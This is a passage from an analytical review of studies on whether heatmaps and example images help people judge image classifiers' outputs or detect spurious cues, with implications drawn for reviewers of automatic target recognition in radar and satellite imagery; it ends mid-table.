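A viewer who sees only whole images has to guess which similarities the model used. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) presents two recognition models that show the viewer these similarities. Each model starts with the 50 training images most similar to the new photograph as a whole. It then divides the photograph into a grid of 49 patches, finds matching patches in each training image, and re-ranks the 50 images by their five best-matching pairs of patches. The most common class among the top 20 images becomes the label. The two models, CHM-Corr and EMD-Corr, differ in how they find the pairs.

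The display shows up to five training images from the predicted class, with boxes around the matching parts. In one example, a model that compared whole images labelled an ibex as a parachute because the training images had a similar cloudy blue sky. CHM-Corr matched mostly parts of the animal and got the label right. ATR models make the same kind of background error, but a single example can't show how often CHM-Corr prevents it.

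The researchers recruited about 60 people online for each of six displays, first to judge labels for ImageNet photographs and then for photographs of 200 bird species. Each person accepted or rejected 30 labels, drawn from equal pools of right and wrong ones. Even the group without explanations saw six sample images of the predicted species before each bird. The table gives the results for birds. Some of the acceptance rates are calculated from the reported accuracy and overall acceptance, assuming half the labels were right, and d′ from the acceptance rates.

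| Display for bird photographs | Accuracy | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65.5% | 90% | 59% | 1.05 |
| Nearest whole images | 64.8% | 96% | 67% | 1.35 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 65.7% | 93% | 61% | 1.17 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 69.7% | 86% | 47% | 1.17 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 64.1% | 93% | 65% | 1.09 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 67.6% | 85% | 50% | 1.04 |

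People who saw the boxes were significantly more accurate than every group that didn't see them, and they accepted far fewer wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a success for marked parts. But people who saw the boxes also rejected more correct labels, and d′ hardly changed; with CHM-Corr, it was 1.17 with or without visible boxes. The boxes seem to have made people stricter without making them better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. Accuracy rose because half of the labels were wrong and people without boxes accepted too many of them.

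The researchers suspect that people became more doubtful when boxes fell on the background or on uninformative parts of the bird. Such boxes would be a sensible reason to reject a label if they appeared mainly when the model was wrong, but the unchanged d′ suggests that they also appeared with correct labels.

The different models are harder to compare, because each group judged a different model's correct and wrong labels. The whole-image model bases its label on the nearest images, so when it is wrong, those images are bound to include convincing examples of the wrong class. This could explain why its users accepted 67% of its wrong labels. Some of its high d′ may also come from its particular set of photographs. Comparing boxes shown with boxes hidden avoids the problem, since both groups judged the same model.

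On ImageNet, where people know most of the objects, the group without explanations was the most accurate, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for people who saw the nearest whole images and 77% to 79% for people who saw boxes. The boxes made no significant difference. The earlier ImageNet experiment had found a benefit from similar images, but all of its groups judged the same model's labels. The 2022 result is therefore weak evidence that examples do harm on familiar objects, and it doesn't support the idea that they help.

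*Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) also tested marked similarities, using TraffickCam, a search engine that helps analysts identify the hotel in a photograph, for example one from an online advertisement linked to human trafficking. TraffickCam returns the most similar room photographs in its database. Every participant saw these photographs, and some could also switch on a heatmap of the areas that made two rooms similar. The experiment therefore tested the value of adding a heatmap to similar images, but not the value of the images themselves.

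The researchers recruited 54 people on a college campus and analysed the results from 45 of them. Participants submitted a ranked list of hotels for each of two easy and two hard photographs, and scored 1 if the right hotel came first, ½ if it came second, and so on. Almost everyone solved the easy photographs. On the hard ones, people with heatmaps averaged 0.69 and people without them averaged 0.63, but the difference was not significant. The heatmaps also had no significant effect on time or, overall, on confidence.

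Wazzan and colleagues could have missed a small effect, especially as they dropped seven people who never opened a heatmap, which left 19 in the heatmap group. In one of their examples, the heatmap marked the decorative scarves across two hotel beds as the main similarity. A careful viewer could then check that resemblance and dismiss it, because the stripes on the scarves differed, as did the lamps outside the marked area.

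### Examples from rival classes

The bird displays in the 2022 study showed only the predicted species. In the *PCNN* (probable-class nearest neighbours) study, Nguyen and colleagues instead tested displays with one image from each of the five most likely classes.

They also used these images to correct the model before anyone saw its output. The classifier first gives every class a confidence score, and the software takes the ten highest. For each of these classes, it retrieves the training image closest to the new photograph. A second network, the comparator, receives the photograph and one of these images and estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 whether they show the same class. The software multiplies this estimate by the classifier's confidence and reports the class with the highest product:

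new score for a class = classifier's confidence × comparator's estimate

In one of their examples, the photograph shows a lazuli bunting, but the classifier's first choice is an indigo bunting.

| Class | Classifier's confidence | Comparator's estimate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo bunting | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blue grosbeak | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Lazuli bunting | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

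The lazuli bunting moves from third place to first. Across all bird test images, this procedure raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%, removing about a fifth of the errors. The improvement was smaller for car models (89.7% to 91.1%) and dog breeds (85.8% to 86.3%).

The comparator has to learn differences that the classifier overlooks, so the researchers trained it on pairs of images from the same class and pairs from classes that the classifier found hard to separate. When they took the second kind of pair from random classes instead, accuracy on birds fell by two points. Re-sorting the likely classes by distance between feature vectors alone gave 60.2% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the comparator's estimates alone. The features used to retrieve similar images are therefore not good enough to decide between look-alikes, and a reviewer shouldn't read much into which neighbour the software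 ranks as closest.

The human test used labels from the corrected model, so the wrong labels in the test were the mistakes that remained after re-sorting. Thirty-three volunteers saw five images from the predicted species, 27 saw one image from each of the five most likely species, and no one worked without examples.

| | Five images from the predicted class | One image from each of five classes |
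|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 77.7% | 50.7% |
| Accuracy, as reported | 54.6% | 64.6% |
| d′ (calculated) | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Criterion c (calculated) | −1.05 | −0.43 |

Also showing people rival classes reduced false acceptances by 27 percentage points, the largest reduction in any of these experiments. Most people accepted almost any prediction when they saw only the predicted class. The *PCNN* paper describes a similar failure in the 2022 study, where people accepted 67% of wrong labels. The paper gives the rate as 81.5%, but that figure covers right and wrong labels together.

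Part of the effect was greater caution, as with the boxes. The reported gain in accuracy is ten points, but the first group happened to receive more wrong labels. With equal numbers of right and wrong labels, the gain would be about eight points. Shifting the first group's threshold to match the second group's, with no change in d′, would have produced about half of that. The other half corresponds to the rise in d′ from 0.58 to 0.82. This rise is encouraging but uncertain, since it is less than twice its standard error of roughly 0.14, even if every answer is treated as independent.

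Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. The corrected bird model is right 88.6% of the time, so 1,000 of its labels would normally include 886 right and 114 wrong ones. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, the results would be:

| Of 1,000 labels | Five images from the predicted class | One image from each of five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted | 89 | 58 |
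| Right labels rejected | 80 | 179 |
| Correct decisions | 831 | 763 |

The rival classes would prevent 31 false acceptances but lead to 99 more rejections of correct labels. That would be worthwhile only if one false acceptance did more harm than about three mistaken rejections. However, people might accept labels more readily once they learned that errors were rare.

A similar tension appears outside image recognition, in the reasoning tasks tested in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). People who saw the AI's predicted probability recovered from 37.5% of its wrong answers and agreed with 75.8% of its right ones, while those who saw written explanations from a language model recovered from 16.2% and agreed with 84.2%. The differences between forms of support were not statistically significant, but people in every group followed right answers much more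 often than they recovered from wrong ones.

Rival examples are a visual form of what *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calls counter-explanations, which give evidence for answers other than the AI's. The paper cites earlier findings that these reduce over-reliance compared with explanations that only support the AI's answer. It also proposes using them when a person's trust in the system is high, which might reduce over-reliance without an equal increase in wrongly rejected answers. An ATR display could similarly add rival examples only when the reviewer has been accepting nearly everything, but none of these image experiments tested that.

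When a model mistakes a lorry for a launcher, a picture of a similar lorry gives the reviewer a reason to look for the launch tubes or count the axles. This only works if the pictures include the right class. When the bird classifier was wrong before correction, the right species was among its next four choices about 82% of the time. In the other 18% of mistakes, all five images would have shown the wrong species.

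### What a radar or satellite library would need

None of these studies tried the rival-class display on overhead images, so how to adapt it is a matter of inference. The display would first need to match viewing angles. In radar images, a launcher and a lorry seen from the same direction could look more alike than two views of the same launcher, so a reviewer shown images from different angles could mistake a difference in angle for a difference in class. The software should therefore choose each rival from images with nearly the same heading and depression angle as the chip, and alert the reviewer when it has none.

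This takes a lot of images. A hypothetical library of 20 vehicle types, with a view every 10 degrees, three depression angles and four kinds of ground, would need 20 × 36 × 3 × 4 = 8,640 chips. Nguyen and colleagues cut their bird library from about 30 images per species to 10 and lost only a quarter of a point in accuracy. But they removed images at random, which would normally leave some variety of poses. Losing every radar view from one side of a vehicle would probably do much more damage than losing the same number at random.

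With backgrounds like those in MSTAR, a search could return images that match the chip's ground instead of its vehicle. A comparator trained on such pairs could also learn to match backgrounds. It would then accept a wrong label because of the same background cues that misled the classifier, and users could mistake its agreement for independent confirmation. To avoid this, developers could train the comparator on pairs that show the same vehicle on different ground and different vehicles on the same ground. They could also retrieve images using only features from the vehicle and its shadow.

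The library would also have to include things that people and models confuse with targets, such as civilian lorries, farm machinery, fuel tanks and decoys, each under its own label. If it contained only military vehicles, a reviewer looking at a lorry would have to choose between military classes such as launcher and tank. The display also needs a clear "none of these" option for objects whose class is missing from the library.

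Even with a complete library, reviewers would still face the problem seen with the Kannada numerals, that of not knowing which differences matter. Novices can compare birds' beaks and wing colours without training, but they would not know whether an extra bright point on a radar image means a different vehicle, a slightly different angle or a toolbox on the roof. Several examples of each rival class might help by showing how much the class varies, but they would crowd the screen. A fair test would give trained and untrained reviewers the same chips with no examples, with examples from the predicted class and with examples from rival classes, and would report separately how often they accept right and wrong detections.

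## Experiments on finding out that a model relies on the wrong cue

Heatmaps have their best record when used to check whether a model relies on the wrong features. The auditor, usually a developer or tester, can choose which images to examine, take time over them, and then retrain or reject the model.

Testing many images helps because weak evidence from each one can be combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the heat falls mainly on the background in 60% of chips for a model that relies on the background and in 20% for a sound one, and that a tester initially considers both equally likely. One chip with heat mainly on the background has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3, which raises the probability that the model relies on the background from 50% to 75%. A chip without it has a ratio of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If six chips out of ten have heat mainly on the background, the combined ratio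 is 3⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 46, and the probability rises to 98%. This calculation treats the chips as independent, but the same error could affect all ten if they show the same field or if the heatmap is too coarse to separate a vehicle from the ground.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that proposed LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

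Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier was right on eight and wrong on a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered the same questions.

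| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but there was no control group that looked at the photographs twice without maps. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, or guessed from the repeated questions that something was wrong. The students also didn't judge a classifier that relied on the right cues, so the maps might have reduced trust in any model. Nearly half of the students had already thought of the snow before seeing the maps.

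An auditor has to decide which explanations to look at, and Ribeiro and colleagues tested ways of choosing them in an experiment with text. They compared two programs that sorted documents by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. One scored 94.0% on held-out documents but only 57.3% on websites from a separate source, because it relied on details such as message headers and authors' names. The other, trained without many of these details, scored 88.6% on the held-out documents and 69.0% on the websites. Online workers who saw explanations for a few documents were good at picking the program that did better on the websites. They did best when software chose the documents to cover as many of the influential words as possible, rather than at random. However, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*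 that no group worked without explanations.

For overhead images, the same approach would show the tester chips whose heatmaps together highlight as many different things as possible, such as vehicles, shadows, tracks and trees, instead of 20 near-copies. Ribeiro and colleagues left the image version for later work. Software can easily match a word across documents, but it has no equally simple way to recognise that patches in two images show the same thing.

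### A stronger test of the same bias

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeated the wolf-and-husky test with better controls. They divided 242 online workers among eight displays. In each of three rounds, workers studied five new photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven others. Heatmaps appeared only with the five studied photographs. The classifier was wrong about half of the photographs, so workers who just named the animal would do badly. One group saw maps of eye-catching areas unrelated to the classifier, to check whether any overlay would help by making people pay more attention.

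The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for six of the eight displays. SmoothGrad, one of the methods, averages the gradients from several noisy copies of an image.

| Display during study | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 53.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |
| Occlusion | 71.0 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
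| SmoothGrad | 68.7 | 75.3 | 78.0 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 65.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map, and the unrelated maps did not help. This is the strongest evidence that people can learn about a background cue from heatmaps, though the participants were not specialists. Grad-CAM's coarse grid presumably did little harm because snow covers much of the picture. In a second task, with leaves from two plant families, the three methods that helped significantly were all finer-grained than Grad-CAM, perhaps because the cues were small features such as veins and edges.

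A third task used kit foxes and red foxes, two species that a ResNet-50 often confuses. None of the six heatmap methods helped people predict the model's answers. Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps showed where to look but not what to look for. Across the three tasks, maps were less useful when the marked parts of the two classes looked more alike. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this correlation does not prove the explanation. It does suggest that heatmaps would expose a launcher detector's reliance on dirt tracks more easily than its confusion of launchers with lorries.

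Colin and colleagues also compared each method's usefulness to people with its faithfulness score, which is based on deleting the highest-ranked pixels. Methods with higher scores were no more useful, and possibly less so. A developer choosing a heatmap method for testers therefore can't rely on this score alone.

Müller cites eight publications for her finding that heatmaps help most with detecting biases. Two of them draw on interviews with AI developers, who described using heatmaps to form and then check ideas about which features a model used. However, in one of the two, by Balayn and colleagues (2022), some experts stopped searching after finding an apparent problem in a few examples. Müller also describes an experiment by Achtibat and colleagues (2023) in which people used heatmaps to decide whether a model relied on an artefact in the data. The heatmaps helped when the model did rely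 on it, but less when it did not.

### Noticing a fault without rejecting the model

Two of Müller's eight publications look less favourable in their authors' own words. One of them, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale.

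| Median rating | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model that relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With two of the methods, the testers rated the background-reliant model lower than the normal one. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as a blank image changes into the actual one, the median rating was the same for both models. Most testers said the heatmaps for the background-reliant model missed the part they expected, yet some still recommended it. The testers rejected the mislabelled model more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Everyone saw heatmaps, so the experiment cannot show how much the heatmaps helped testers beyond seeing the predictions alone.

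The heatmaps themselves probably didn't cause the testers' uncertainty. In a separate check without people, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on birds against sky and dogs against bamboo. It then classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the matching animal. For all 15 heatmap methods, the background part of the heatmap was similar to the heatmap of the same scene without an animal. So a tester can see heat in the wrong place and still not know how serious the problem is. If a launcher model's heatmap highlights a dirt track, the model might fail wherever there is no track, or it might use the track only as minor support. Finding out which is true requires an experiment on the model, such as changing the ground in the image.

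People also misread heatmaps. Müller reports that in a study by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), people could not always tell from heatmaps whether a model had used the picture's content or a caption written on the image. When a heatmap colours both, the viewer has to judge which mattered more. The result suggests that even a cue with a clear position that anyone can recognise, such as a caption, can be hard to identify as the one the model used.

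Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested whether an ideal heatmap would solve the problem. They recruited 43 people with machine learning experience, excluded one, and divided the rest among seven displays, only about six to each. The participants compared two models meant to detect buses and trains. One model's training images had cars, vans and trucks labelled as buses or trains, so it had learned to detect the wrong vehicles. After studying 32 examples, participants chose which model they thought was more likely to be right on new images or better to deploy.

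The "oracle" map was an artificial explanation that the researchers drew by simple rules, so that the difference between the two models' maps always indicated the better answer. Some groups saw maps only while studying, and others also saw them during the questions.

| Correct choices between models | Maps while studying only | Maps throughout |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
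| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People without maps scored 67.8%. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Im and colleagues found no significant difference between this group and any other. With such small groups, they could easily have missed a useful gain, and SmoothGrad's consistently low scores might also be due to chance. But people shown the oracle still gave many wrong answers, apparently because they interpreted its simple rules in very different ways.

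The oracle did help people describe the fault. About 42% of its users mentioned that one model responded to cars and similar vehicles, compared with 17% of people without maps and 12.5% of those with real heatmaps. In a second task, about how blurring part of an image would affect a model, real heatmaps seem to have distracted people from a simple pattern. Without maps, 83% noticed that blurring never changed a negative answer, compared with 12.5% with real maps. These percentages also come from very few people. Im and colleagues did not test spurious correlations, so their results do not contradict the wolf experiments. Their bad model is more like a launcher detector that has learned to report any large lorry.

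### Cues that nobody suspects

A tester can easily guess that snow might be the cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the tester has no idea what the cue might be. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three artificial cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, stripes, or a blurred background.

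To confirm that a model relied on a cue, the researchers measured a "spurious score". They took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the chosen class, added the cue, and counted how many switched to that class:

spurious score = images that switch to the class / images tested

A model counted as spurious if the score exceeded 0.85, and as normal if it stayed below 0.1 for every cue and class. For example, a developer might paste a dirt track into 200 chips that a model does not classify as launchers. If the model then classifies 174 of them as launchers, the score is 0.87, and the model depends heavily on tracks.

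When the researchers knew the cue and used images that contained it, the heatmaps revealed the tags and stripes but were less effective for the blur. A tester who doesn't know the cue may choose images that lack it, and a heatmap cannot mark a hospital tag that isn't in the image. On images without the cue, the explanations did not reliably distinguish models that relied on it from normal ones. The heatmaps could also mark a cue that the model did not rely on, so even a tester who had guessed the cue correctly might reject a sound model.

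Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate models for deployment. They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Participants saw predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept the tester defines in advance, such as stripes.

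Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect the problem. With it, the researchers found evidence of a benefit only for TCAV, and only for visible cues. Müller counts this study among those in which heatmaps helped, but the study's own summary does not support that. The result is also discouraging for example-based explanations, although the images ranked as most influential on a prediction can differ from those the model rates as most similar.

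*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, another 2022 paper, is more optimistic. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. The paper proposes a common measure for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. Such a measure can identify explanations that contain the necessary information, but testers still have to notice and understand that information.

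The wolf experiments also fit this pattern, even though nobody told the participants about the snow. It was visible in the photographs, and 12 of the 27 students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study guessed that it mattered before seeing a heatmap. A tester of overhead imagery can similarly guess that roads, runways or tree lines might matter, but not a cue that only one unusual site would reveal.

### Cues that cannot be seen as a place

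A heatmap also works best when the cue occupies a particular part of the image and people can recognise it there, as with snow. A blurred background has a location, but a viewer who sees it coloured red may think the model is responding to an object in the background. Some cues have no particular location. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner that took the X-ray.

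Alqaraawi and colleagues found signs that heatmaps draw people's attention away from such properties. They asked 64 people with a technical background whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs, and which features it responded to. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training images with the network's results, including successes, misses and false alarms. Half also saw heatmaps for these images.

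When people saw heatmaps, 84% of the features they mentioned were ones a map could point to, such as legs, ears or outlines. Without heatmaps, only 55% were, and people more often mentioned the background or colour. Focusing on parts is useful if the model relies on them, but it could lead a tester to overlook contrast, lighting or blur.

The heatmaps improved prediction only slightly. People who saw them predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who did not (p = 0.045). The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants did not know this proportion, but their lower scores show how little they had learned about the network. They did worst on the network's mistakes, predicting fewer than half of the false alarms and misses correctly.

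In overhead images, cues range from obvious objects to properties that even an expert might not see. The table applies the results to three hypothetical cues for a launcher detector.

| Cue | What a faithful heatmap could show | What the tester would still need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A dirt track beside the vehicle | Heat on the track | How much the model depends on it |
| The brightness or texture of radar clutter | Heat on the ground | Which property of the ground matters |
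| The noise pattern of one sensor | Heat almost anywhere, including on the vehicle | That there is a cue at all |

Sensor noise is the hardest of these cues to detect with a heatmap because it also covers the vehicle. A model could identify launchers by the noise from the sensor that supplied most of the launcher chips, and its heatmaps could still highlight the launchers. A tester would have to compare chips of the same vehicles from different sensors, or add the suspected noise to other chips and calculate the spurious score.

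Combining heatmaps with similar images might help testers notice that a model relies on clutter. Müller reports that in several studies, people did better when a heatmap came with information about what the model had found in the marked area, in some cases similar examples from the dataset. If a heatmap marked the ground and the tester also saw other patches that produced the same response, they might notice that all of them were unusually bright. However, Müller warns that researchers often design these studies to show the advantages of their own new method, and none of the combinations she describes involved radar clutter.

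### Testers or reviewers

These results favour giving heatmaps to developers and testers first, because they can run further tests and act on the results, while a reviewer deciding on a single chip cannot. A tester can use a heatmap without recognising the exact cue. If the heatmaps for most launcher chips highlight the ground, the tester can hide or replace the ground and measure how the model's accuracy changes, as in the masking tests on radar images. The tester can then collect more varied training images or limit where the model may operate.

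There is a good case for showing heatmaps to reviewers too, because they also see many images. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, ordinary online workers studied 15 photographs with Grad-CAM maps and could then predict the biased classifier's output 84% of the time. The whole experiment took them about five to eight minutes. A reviewer who sees hundreds of chips a week has far more chances to notice a pattern, and may know the terrain better than the developers do. If the heatmaps keep highlighting the same kind of track, an experienced reviewer might be the first to notice.

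But the online workers had advantages that a reviewer usually lacks. They saw the classifier's answers for both animals, half of those answers were wrong, and most people can recognise a mistake about a wolf or a husky. A reviewer sees only the chips that the model reported as targets. Without seeing tracks where the model reported nothing, or launchers it missed in open fields, the reviewer can't easily tell whether the model relies on the track or launchers tend to be parked there. The reviewer may also never learn which accepted detections were wrong.

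Knowing the cue might not help the reviewer with the next decision either. Like a warning based on masking tests, it makes the reviewer more suspicious in general. But someone who knows that a classifier calls every animal on snow a wolf still has to look at the animal to tell whether the answer is right.

Reviewers could learn more from experience if organisations also showed them chips that the model did not report and told them the results of later checks. Reviewers could also pass recurring odd heatmaps to testers, who have the means to investigate them. Researchers could use Colin and colleagues' method to test whether this works. Two groups would review chips for several weeks, one with heatmaps and one without, and then predict the model's output on new chips, half of which it had classified wrongly. At the end, both groups should also accept or reject detections without heatmaps,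 since learning to predict the model might not make them better at catching its mistakes.

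## Trials with trained operators and with overhead images

In practice, trained people review detections, but most participants in the experiments so far were online workers or students, and most looked at ordinary photographs. Two studies come closer to the real task. One tested trained operators with heatmaps from ATR software, but it used sonar images of the seabed. The other used satellite images, but its participants were untrained and its explanations came from people instead of a model.

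### Sonar operators hunting for mines

Navies search the seabed for mines with synthetic aperture sonar, which works much like SAR but uses sound. An object typically appears as a bright patch with a shadow behind it, and the operator decides whether it is a mine or something harmless, such as a rock. The task is therefore closer to radar target recognition, in both its images and its decision, than judging a dog's breed from a photograph is.

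In *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024), Richard and colleagues applied several heatmap methods to convolutional networks that classify such images. They then tested operators with no assistance, with the network's output, and with the network's output plus a heatmap. Heatmaps did not improve the operators' classifications and lengthened their response times, though half of the operators saw some use in them. An earlier conference paper, *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, appears to describe the same trial and reports the same results.

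The middle level of assistance makes it possible to separate the effect of the heatmap from that of the network's output. However, the two papers' abstracts do not report the number of operators or their error rates, so it is unclear how large a benefit the trial could have missed.

The measures might also hide an effect of heatmaps on how often operators accept the network's wrong detections. The conference paper lists the probability of classification, the probability of false alarm and the time taken. The probability of false alarm usually covers all the harmless objects in a test, including those that the network classified correctly. In an invented example, a test contains 200 harmless objects and the network calls 20 of them mines. Without heatmaps, an operator accepts 8 of these and adds 2 false alarms of their own. With heatmaps, the operator accepts 12 and again adds 2. The probability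 of false alarm rises only from 5% to 7%, although the operator accepts 60% of the wrong detections instead of 40%.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detections accepted (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 60% |
| False alarms in total (of 200) | 10 | 14 |
| Probability of false alarm | 5% | 7% |

The false acceptance rate rises by 20 points, but the probability of false alarm rises by only two, which could easily be indistinguishable from chance in a small trial. An equally large improvement would be just as hard to detect. The sonar result is good evidence that heatmaps did not make operators much better overall, but weaker evidence about how operators treated the network's mistakes.

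The problem the researchers set out to solve helps explain the favourable opinions. They write that mine-warfare operators still hardly accept ATR, even though its performance approaches that of human experts. If operators reject good advice because it comes without reasons, a heatmap could be useful in making them more willing to accept it, but it could also make them more willing to accept bad advice. Some operators may have thought that heatmaps would help them learn how the network tends to behave over many missions, which is closer to auditing a model than to judging one image.

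### Building damage in satellite images

In *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge building damage from pairs of satellite images taken before and after a disaster. The task requires people to interpret small structures from above and decide whether to follow an AI's assessment, though it involves no military targets.

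In the first of two studies, 60 online workers rated the damage shown in images on a four-level scale from none to destroyed. They marked the evidence on the images and wrote explanations meant to convince others. The researchers identified four main types of explanation.

| Type of explanation | What it relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal argument | Traces of a disaster and what they imply | Water surrounds the house, so the flood must have damaged it |
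| Before and after | Differences between the two images | The roof was intact before and now has a hole |
| Extent of damage | How much of the building is affected | Most of the roof is missing, but the walls still stand |
| Wider damage | Other buildings and the surroundings | The whole street is in ruins, so the damage is severe |

In the second study, 60 other online workers saw some of these explanations and were led to believe that an AI had produced them. Each participant judged four cases. The supposed AI rated the damage correctly in three of them, marking the right location in one, a partly right location in another and a wrong location in the third. Its damage rating was wrong in the fourth case.

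Participants rated the damage and marked its location five times for each case, first from the images alone, then after seeing the AI's rating, its marks on the image, notes attached to the marks, and finally an overall explanation. The researchers could therefore see which piece of information changed people's minds.

When the AI's rating was wrong, participants' accuracy changed significantly more favorably with the causal argument than with any of the other three types, measured from the step where they saw only the rating to the step where they saw everything. With the other three, accuracy fell because participants abandoned correct ratings to agree with the AI. With the causal argument, accuracy improved most when the written notes appeared. One participant disagreed with the reasoning and returned to their own first rating with more conviction.

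The same type of explanation did harm when the rating was right but the location was wrong. Participants located the damage much less accurately as soon as they saw the misplaced marks, and became more confident. Over the whole sequence, the causal argument misled them about the location significantly more than the before-and-after comparison or the extent of damage did. Many participants moved their own marker to match the misplaced mark, when they could have taken it as a sign that something was wrong with the AI's assessment.

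This is a reason to doubt that reviewers would automatically treat heat in the wrong place as a warning. In the damage task, though, the mark was the AI's claim about where the damage was, and participants first had to find the damaged building themselves. An ATR chip already shows the reported object in the middle, so a reviewer could more easily notice that the heat lies elsewhere.

The comparison between types of explanation is also fragile, because Morrison and colleagues tested each type in each case with only one image and 15 people. For the wrong rating, the causal argument came with a wildfire, the before-and-after comparison with a hurricane, and the other two types with floods. The wildfire image may have been easier to judge, or its causal argument may have been unusually poor and so easy to dismiss. The significance tests account for differences between people but not between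 images, so they support the conclusion that these four examples had different effects, but not that causal arguments generally protect people from an AI's mistakes.

If the effect is real, it is probably because readers can check an argument. Someone told that a house must be damaged because there is water around it can see that the conclusion does not follow. With a heatmap over the water, the viewer would have to guess the inference. Similarly, a reviewer might find it easier to reject a launcher detection if the software displayed text listing the nearby dirt track as the reason than if it only colored the track red.

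Software that wrote such sentences would have to describe the model's actual reasons, which is hard to guarantee. Clinicians reading chest X-rays were also less accurate with written explanations than with heatmaps when the AI was wrong, which is another reason for caution. Fluent text may persuade people more often than it helps them notice a flaw. The damage study supports testing explanations that people can check, but it did not test heatmaps or images retrieved by a model.

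Participants in the damage study generally found the explanations most helpful when the AI was right about both the damage and its location, which is when a reviewer least needs help. Operators' favourable opinions of heatmaps could also come from cases where the AI was right, so a trial should collect opinions on right and wrong outputs separately.

### Showing where a target may be

Kneusel and Mozer's restaurant search also used satellite images, but its boxes and graded red tint showed only where the network had detected possible restaurants, not why. Any classifier that gives a confidence score for each location could produce the same kind of display, even one that relied entirely on car parks.

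A graded tint and a Grad-CAM heatmap can look much alike, even though their colours mean different things. Suppose a network reports one launcher with a confidence of 0.55 and another with 0.95. With Kneusel and Mozer's method, the first launcher would have a paler tint than the second. With a typical rescaled heatmap, both chips would have a fully red area. A reviewer used to the graded tint could easily mistake the heatmap's red for a sign of high confidence. An interface that offers both displays should use different colours for them.

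According to the studies of visual inspection that Müller cites, wrong highlights can lead people to overlook targets that are present and to report targets that are absent. Someone reviewing a single chip is less at risk of the first error, because the search is already over, but still fully at risk of the second.

### The missing test

Eight studies in Müller's review used images that experts normally classify. Six used medical images, one used sonar images and one used chess positions, so none used overhead imagery. She excluded studies that tested only similar-image explanations. A limited search for trials from 2024 to 2026 with imagery analysts, military operators or drone crews found none that tested heatmaps or similar-image explanations on wrong ATR detections in overhead imagery. Such trials may exist, particularly in military organisations that do not publish their results.

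The closest published studies each lack a different part of the task.

| Study | Images | People | What they saw besides the images | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard and colleagues | Sonar images of the seabed | Trained operators | Network output, with or without heatmaps | Overhead imagery |
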